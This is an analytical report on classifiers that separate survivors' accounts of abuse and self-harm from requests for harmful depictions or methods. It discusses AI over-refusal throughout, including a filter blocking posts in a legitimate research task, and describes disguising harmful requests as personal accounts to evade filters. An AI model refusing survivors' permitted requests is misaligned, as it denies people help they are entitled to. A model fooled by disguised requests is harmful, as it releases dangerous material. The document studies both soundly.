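An average over all restricted messages can mislead because the rule applies to each message. Suppose a service blocks 100 messages and 60 are harmful requests. If the two errors are weighted equally (1:1), that looks acceptable. But if only four of the 20 lowest-scoring blocked messages are requests, the service should let those 20 through. Companies should therefore report how many of the messages just over the threshold are survivors' accounts.

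Chatbot companies would also need to sample messages that their systems allowed, to find the harmful requests they missed and to learn how many survivors' accounts there are in total. Without that total, nobody can work out what share of survivors get turned away. The companies should count soft refusals separately, and include messages that a filter stopped before they reached the model.

Companies should break the figures down by kind of abuse and, where they can do so without collecting sensitive data, by dialect. In the firearm interviews, the average loss was 44%, but losses were up to 65% for some men. Companies would also have to publish the rates for each system and each major update. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, Fasching and Lelkes compared seven moderation systems on the same sentences and found that they often disagreed, especially about groups defined by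 education, interests or class.

Researchers can't work out the costs *R* and *A* from error rates. Refusing people in distress as an experiment would be unethical, but companies already change their models often, and some updates raise or lower refusals by accident. Researchers could compare how often users rephrased the message, left, or followed a link to support just before and after such a change. Google's May 2025 update might have allowed this comparison if anyone outside the company had been able to see the data.

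## Which features separate accounts from requests

A better classifier needs features that differ between accounts and requests. These could range from grammar to the kind of service a person is using. A reliable feature has to work on new platforms and in other languages, and keep working when writers have a reason to imitate it.

A simple ratio measures how much a feature helps:

strength = share of accounts with the feature ÷ share of requests with the feature

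In an invented example, 90% of accounts and 10% of requests are in the first person. The strength of this feature is the ratio of the two rates, 9, so first-person writing multiplies the odds that a message is an account by nine. If people who want forbidden material learn that first-person requests get through, and 60% of requests now use the first person, the strength falls to 1.5, although survivors write as before. People sometimes present harmful requests as personal accounts, so a score measured on writers who weren't disguising their requests may be too high for real use.

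### Classifiers from the #MeToo period

Researchers built some of the earliest classifiers for survivors' accounts to collect and study those accounts. For *#YouToo?*, Ghosh Chowdhury, Sawhney and colleagues (2019) gathered tweets using 70 words and phrases common in posts about sexual harassment, such as "molested me". Annotators labeled 1,126 of the 5,119 tweets as personal recollections, with a kappa of 0.83. The other tweets were news, awareness campaigns, jokes, other people's experiences and unrelated uses of the hashtag.

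Their model learned general English from Wikipedia, then the style of tweets, and finally the labels. It reached 96% accuracy on tweets held back for testing. Labeling every tweet "not a recollection" would have scored about 78%, and an older method based on short word sequences and sentence structure scored 91%.

None of the categories was a request for a harmful depiction. The classifier learned to tell survivors from journalists, campaigners and people making jokes, which is a different problem and probably an easier one. The researchers also retrained the same kind of model on hate speech and political opinions, where it reached 93% and 67%. This tests whether the training method works on other subjects, but not whether the recollection classifier would work on another platform. The researchers had also removed all non-English words from their data.

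Searching for specific phrases can also find accounts quite precisely. *Exploring Gender-Based Toxic Speech on Twitter in Context of the #MeToo movement* (2023) describes a search of tweets containing #MeToo for 28 words and phrases, such as "he grabbed my". The search found 27,930 tweets. In a check of 200 of them, 8% were false positives, compared with 14% for an earlier method. That check can't measure how many survivors used other words.

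The share of tweets that were survivors' accounts also varied with the collection method. It was 7.9% in that dataset, 22% in Ghosh Chowdhury's, and 11% in a sample cited in *#MeToo on Campus* (2020). A classifier's accuracy on one of these collections therefore does not reliably predict its accuracy on another.

### Newer datasets on self-harm and abuse

Since 2025, researchers have published larger collections with more detailed labels. *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (Hasan, 2026) sorts posts into suicidal and non-suicidal. For *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025), clinicians labeled posts about self-harm, suicidal thoughts and several kinds of abuse. *VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026) covers indirect expressions of distress, many of them from Singapore.

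| Dataset | Size | What the labels separate | Requests for harmful material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh Chowdhury and colleagues | 5,119 tweets | Personal recollections from everything else | No label |
| Hasan | 37,821 Reddit posts | Suicidal from non-suicidal posts | No label |
| Byun and colleagues | 1,020 Reddit posts labeled by clinicians | Seven kinds of crisis, each ongoing or past | No label |
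| Tan and colleagues | 10,003 prompts | Intent, the purpose of the message, and suitable responses | Partly covered by "exploration" |

Some of the non-suicidal posts Hasan used came from forums on subjects like geopolitics. A program could classify those posts well by topic alone, without learning how people disclose suicidal thoughts.

In a harder test by Byun and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 assigned exactly the right set of labels to 82% of 600 posts, and a majority vote of that model, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 84.5%. These models are from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. The models received written instructions and a few examples rather than thousands of training posts, so they are less likely to have learned patterns specific to one forum. But all the posts came from Reddit, so the result is weak evidence about other platforms.

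Tan and colleagues come closer to separating disclosure from method-seeking. Their "exploration" label covers messages that seek information, sensation or experience related to self-harm. But it groups questions about methods with statements like "I wanted to see what it feels like", which could be part of an account.

*Opir* (2026) describes a safety classifier that makes more useful distinctions. It has separate labels for suicidal thoughts, requests for lethal means, encouragement of suicide and the aftermath of an attempt. A service could use these labels to treat a disclosure differently from promotion or a request for a method. But the labels all belong to one group, "suicide risk", so a developer who blocked the whole group would also block people describing how they feel.

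### Grammar and the target of the act

Many people use the first person to mention something they haven't experienced, so first-person wording alone doesn't establish that a text is an account. *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible* (2026) describes a search for Reddit posts that combined a first-person disclosure phrase with a mental health term. Of 12,724 candidate posts, only 4,679 (37%) passed a stricter check that the writers attributed the condition to themselves.

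Ghosh Chowdhury's classifier made similar mistakes. It labeled both a joke about being "raped" in a video game and a tweet that quoted a friend's account in the first person as recollections. The researchers also removed common words using a standard list that includes "I", "me" and "my". If they applied the list as described, the classifier reached 96% with few first-person pronouns in its input.

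The past tense is more useful for judging urgency than for telling accounts from requests. More than half of the crisis labels in Byun's test set were for something ongoing, so a rule that identified accounts by the past tense would miss many of them. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations, includes rules against flagging past self-harm that users say they are managing. But this distinction is hard for models. GPT-5's F1 score was 0.90 for ongoing self-harm and 0.70 for past self-harm.

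Neither feature transfers well between languages. Japanese speakers often leave out the subject, and Mandarin verbs don't change with tense. Both features are trivial to imitate, and neither should determine whether a service restricts a message.

Whether the writer was the target of the act is a more useful feature than whether the message contains "I". Byun and colleagues labeled only the poster's own experiences, so they counted "My partner hits me" but not "My friend was raped". The three main error patterns they describe don't include confusing the poster with someone else, which suggests that models handle this distinction fairly well. More often, the models disagreed with the clinicians about the kind of harm, for example by calling sexual contact between two children child abuse.

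A rule should protect people who report abuse on someone else's behalf as well as targets who speak for themselves. One tweet that Ghosh Chowdhury's classifier had trouble classifying was a parent's plea to a senator about a daughter whose teacher had assaulted her. Restricting that tweet would be wrong, even though the parent isn't the target. The scheme in *FHSTP@EXIST 2025 Benchmark* covers such cases by counting reports in either the first or the third person.

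The target also isn't always clear from the text. Survivors may write only "the same thing happened to me", as one did in a tweet that Ghosh Chowdhury's classifier missed. The target should work across languages better as a feature than pronouns do. However, anyone can claim to be a victim, so this feature can support an account but can't prove that it is genuine.

### Condemnation and detail

Quoting an abuser and condemning the words is good evidence of an account or counter-speech. Models make fewer mistakes when the condemnation is explicit, as Gligorić and colleagues found for false claims. But many survivors, like the writer of the ex-partner post (a), don't condemn anything.

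Datasets often have no obvious category for a post in which a woman reports an incident without comment. For example, the contest described in *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026* has two categories for the intention behind sexist memes, and such a post fits neither: one is for producing or inciting sexism, and the other is for depicting it with the explicit aim of condemning it.

Condemnation of the harm is easy to add to a text, and its wording varies with language and community. A service could reasonably count it in a writer's favour, but shouldn't count its absence against anyone.

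The style of the detail seems more promising, because clinical and sexualised descriptions of the same injury read very differently, but survivors don't always use clinical language. One poster in Byun's dataset described penetration without permission in crude, offhand words and asked whether it was "really THAT bad". The clinicians, GPT-5 and Claude all labeled it as a past rape, so the lack of clinical language didn't prevent the models from recognising the account.

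Classifiers can also miss vague accounts. Ghosh Chowdhury's classifier missed "He was my teacher and I was 12", which contains no explicit detail. People recognize it as an account of abuse because they know how such stories usually continue.

Grading self-harm content by severity can also group accounts with promotion. *BingoGuard* (2025), which introduces moderation tools with risk levels, rates accounts of experiences without extreme graphic detail as less severe than instructions. That ranking fits the case for withholding methods from everyone. But its description of more severe content lists "fantasies or wishes of self-harm" alongside mockery of survivors, so someone who admits to wanting to hurt herself could get the same grade as someone who taunts her for it.

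Sexualised detail is a useful warning sign, because a user who wants sexualised material can disguise the grammar of a request more easily than that detail. A clinical tone is easy to fake. Instructional detail can justify restricting a text, but it doesn't show why someone wrote it. All of these judgements need testing in each language, especially since Meta and the Oversight Board disagreed about two lines of Swedish text.

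### Expressed distress

Hasan found phrases such as "no hope" and "just a burden" in posts from people with suicidal thoughts. A classifier can learn these phrases, but many people express distress without using them. Experts who advised Tan and colleagues noted that young Singaporeans use coded expressions, including "sewer slide" for suicide and "barcode" for self-harm scars. A classifier trained on plain English might miss both.

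Models can also overinterpret mentions of distress. A poster in Byun's dataset described how medication changes had caused panic attacks, and briefly mentioned having been afraid of self-harm. The clinicians found no crisis, but GPT-5 and Claude both labeled the post as past self-harm.

A small Japanese trial suggests that longer texts don't solve the problem. Sachiko Kita, head of the Institute of Trauma Recovery in Japan, built an AI tool to classify survivors' stages of recovery from interview transcripts. *Intentional By Design* (Holden, 2026), an article for the survivor support organisation Our Wave, reports that Kita tested the tool on transcripts from 17 Japanese survivors and found very low agreement with trained interviewers.

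The tool tended to classify struggling survivors as hopeful. Some had repeatedly described painful loops and overwhelming emotions, but a single hopeful sentence at the end moved them into a more recovered category. Kita also points out that a text-based tool cannot detect survivors' tone or body language.

People can rate recovery more consistently, at least after practice. *Trauma Recovery Rubric* describes two researchers, from the United States and Greece, who refined their definitions until their ratings of 36 interviews agreed. It is unclear whether Kita's tool used the same rubric. Kita doesn't seem to have published a full report of the trial, and Holden doesn't give an agreement score or name the underlying model. Everyone in the trial was a survivor, so the trial didn't test whether the tool could tell an account from a request.

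Still, it is a good reason not to let a model judge from a transcript how distressed someone is and use that to decide whether to believe them. A calm survivor would seem less genuine than an upset one, and someone imitating a survivor could seem more genuine by writing more sadly. Distress also doesn't rule out a harmful request. The user who asks about a method (d) may be sincere about every painful week he describes. Services should use distress to choose a supportive reply, not as proof of an account.

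### The help requested and what the reply would add

The kind of help someone requests is harder to fake than the story around it. A person who wants a harmful depiction can invent a history, but they eventually have to ask for the depiction, because asking only for a police statement will get them a police statement.

*Extracting Incidents, Effects, and Requested Advice from MeToo Posts* (2023) describes a model that searches accounts of sexual harassment for sentences about what happened, how it affected the survivor and what advice they want. The model was meant to help people respond, but a safety system could use the same division to apply its rules to the requested advice rather than to the incident.

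Work on mental health chatbots also singles out questions about methods. *Beyond Simulations* lists a user's recent research into suicide methods as one reason to flag them. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) lists questions about methods as a trigger for its self-harm protocol, which keeps the conversation going after the system raises an alarm. These are design choices rather than evidence of accuracy. The closest evidence comes from Ferrao and colleagues, whose classifier improved when they rewarded it for stating the user's goal correctly.

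Some requests remain ambiguous. Both a woman who thinks someone drugged her and the person who drugged her might ask how long the drug stays detectable. Many accounts, including the ex-partner post, contain no request, so this feature helps little with them. It is still the best feature in the message itself. The distinction between asking for a report and asking for a method doesn't depend on one language's grammar, although nobody has published a direct test of how well it transfers across languages.

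A service can also compare the likely reply with what the user has supplied. If a survivor pastes in her account and asks for a police statement (b), the reply should change the order, wording and format without adding any acts or injuries. If a user asks for an invented scene of sexual violence (c), everything graphic in the reply is new. In example (d), the method is the dangerous part, and it would also be new.

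People can't get around this comparison as easily by imitating a survivor's account, because someone who wants a graphic scene would have to write it themselves for the reply to add nothing harmful.

How much a reply adds to the user's text does not fully separate accounts from requests. Polishing a threat may make it more frightening without adding information, and rewriting a description could sexualise the person in it. A survivor working on a memoir might reasonably want help developing a scene, and that reply would add a lot. OpenAI's early-2025 rule on transforming text was based on a similar idea, but no one seems to have measured how accurately a classifier can judge what a reply adds.

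This is probably the most robust feature for chatbots. It should carry over between languages because it relies on comparing two texts rather than finding particular words, but that needs testing.

### Conversation history and the service in use

A longer conversation gives a chatbot more evidence, but the history often contains nothing relevant. *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* (2025) describes a manual review of 150 Reddit users who had posted in a forum for people with suicidal thoughts. Before their first post there, 87% had written nothing explicitly suicidal. The others had expressed distress only vaguely. Their first post in the forum was often explicit.

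These were public posts, and people may open up sooner with a chatbot. Still, the result makes it risky to treat a sudden disclosure as suspicious. A consistent history can support an account, since inventing one takes more effort than adding "this happened to me" to a request, but the lack of one is little evidence against it.

The service a message is sent to is harder to fake. Tan and colleagues distinguish counselling chats, forum posts, searches and intake forms because the same words can serve different purposes in each. A description of self-harm in an intake form may simply answer one of the form's questions. Before anyone reads it, a message to a legal support tool is also far more likely to be a survivor's account than one sent to a general chatbot.

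A known service is strong evidence about what most users need, though anyone can open a support app and ask for something else. This evidence helps only if the model takes it into account. When Byun and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to label 600 posts for crisis research, Google's filter blocked 14 of them for prohibited content. This is only 2.3%, but the task plainly called for analysis rather than a depiction.

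The features compare as follows. Most of the judgements about imitation are reasoning, because researchers have rarely tested it.

| Feature | New platforms and languages | When writers imitate it | Sensible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person and past tense | Weak | Fails easily | Minor clue; tense can help judge urgency |
| Being the target | Fair; often implicit | Fails easily | Supports an account; shouldn't exclude people who speak for others |
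| Quotation with condemnation | Fair; wording varies | Fails easily | Counts in the writer's favour when present |
| Clinical or sexualised detail | Needs local testing | Clinical tone fails; sexualised content is harder to hide | Warning sign for depictions |
| Expressed distress | Weak | Fails easily | Choosing a supportive reply |
| Kind of help requested | Promising but untested | Holds up fairly well | Main test of the message |
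| What the reply would add | Promising but untested | Holds up best | Main test for chatbots |
| History and service | Service rules may need changing | History can fail; service holds up better | Context and starting odds |

### When harmful requests are rare

Even a classifier that uses good features can be wrong about most of the messages it flags. Suppose that 10,000 people write to a service and 2% of their messages are harmful requests. The classifier catches 90% of those requests and wrongly flags 5% of everything else:

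| | Messages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 200 | 180 |
| Other messages | 9,800 | 490 |
| Total | 10,000 | 670 |

So 490 of the 670 flags, or 73%, are wrong. The odds give the same answer:

odds after a flag = (2 ÷ 98) × (90 ÷ 5) ≈ 0.37

A flagged message therefore has about a 27% chance of being a request. For half of its flags to be right, the classifier would have to cut its false alarm rate from 5% to about 1.8%. Under the earlier rule for weighing the two errors, blocking every flagged message makes sense only if missing a request is at least 2.7 times as bad as blocking a message that isn't one.

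Not all of the 490 wrongly flagged messages would come from survivors, but many would if the classifier reacts to words about abuse. If people learn to disguise their requests and the classifier catches only 60% of them, it flags 120 requests along with the same 490 messages, and 80% of its flags are wrong.

A second check that examines what each flagged user is asking for can reduce wrong flags. Suppose it keeps 90% of the requests and clears 80% of the other messages. That leaves 162 requests and 98 other messages, so only 38% of the remaining flags are wrong, but the service misses 18 more requests. This calculation assumes that the second check can correct the first one's mistakes. If both rely on the same explicit words, the second may clear far fewer survivors.

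Real moderation systems can miss most harmful posts even when most of their labels are correct. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) examined the default system on the social network Bluesky. They agreed with 83.7% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 labeled posts. But in a random sample of 1,000 posts, the system had labeled only 22.2% of those they considered harmful. They had no separate figures for survivors.

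Automation also varied by subject. The median delay before Bluesky applied its "porn" label was 7.1 seconds, compared with 8.4 days for "rude". Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that software handles sexual material while people make more of the subtler decisions. Most of the sexual posts contained images, so Bluesky may handle written accounts differently. Only 49% of posts with a self-harm label were in English, which is a good reason not to trust a classifier tested only in English.

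### A dataset and trial that would settle the question

The most useful dataset would contain accounts and harmful requests from the same services, in several languages. It would also include messages that are both, like the question about a method. If 2% of messages were harmful requests, a random sample of 10,000 would contain only about 200 of them, so the researchers would need to add more and then adjust the results to reflect ordinary traffic.

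In *The Uli Dataset*, Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues (2023) studied gendered abuse in Hindi, Tamil and Indian English. They scored a large collection of tweets with existing models and drew posts from across the range of scores, which brought in both obvious cases and ones that confuse classifiers. Researchers studying survivors' accounts could use the same method, but they should also keep a purely random sample, since existing models may give some accounts misleadingly low or high scores.

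The researchers also found that, without the surrounding conversation, each annotator imagined a context, which affected whether they labelled a post abusive. The researchers eventually asked separate questions about posts directed at people of marginalised genders and posts directed at others. For survivors' accounts, it would be better to show annotators the service and the earlier messages wherever privacy allows.

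Annotators should label each feature separately, along with whether the message contains an account, a request or both. They also need an "unsure" option that is kept in the final data. *Before the Labels* (2026) describes a system that looked for suicidality in clinical notes and merged "unsure" with "negative". Notes that explicitly ruled out suicidal intent then had the same label as notes that left it unclear, so a program trained on the merged label can't learn to tell them apart.

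Annotators should include survivors, clinicians and moderators, and the dataset should preserve their disagreements. Tan and colleagues built six automated profiles, each based on one practitioner's labels for 30 cases. The same model's replies fully satisfied one peer-support profile 90.5% of the time and another 64.8% of the time. Part of that difference arose because some profiles had more requirements than others, but a single average would hide the difference.

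Researchers could test each feature by training classifiers with and without it, holding back at least one platform and one language for the final test. They would also ask a separate team to rewrite harmful requests to resemble accounts, keep those rewrites private, and measure how much less each feature helps on them. The most important features are those that still help on both the held-back data and the rewrites. To estimate a 5% rate of wrongly flagged accounts to within about one percentage point, researchers would need roughly 1,800 accounts for each platform or language.

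Our Wave is designing a benchmark that could supply part of this. Holden says it plans to test how ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok reply in a crisis, how consistently they respond to different survivors, and how they respond to users who haven't yet named what happened to them. Survivors would review the replies. As described, the benchmark wouldn't include harmful requests, so a model could score well by treating every message as a genuine account.

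A live trial would also have to measure what happens to users. A service could randomly assign users whose messages it already refuses to either the existing response or a new policy, under which the response depends on the help requested and what the reply would add. Both versions would withhold methods of self-harm, and staff would stop the trial if the new replies proved dangerous. Reviewers who didn't know which policy a user had received would then count the survivors who got the help they asked for and the people who obtained forbidden material. If the new policy helped many more survivors without letting through more harmful requests, including disguised ones, the service should adopt it.
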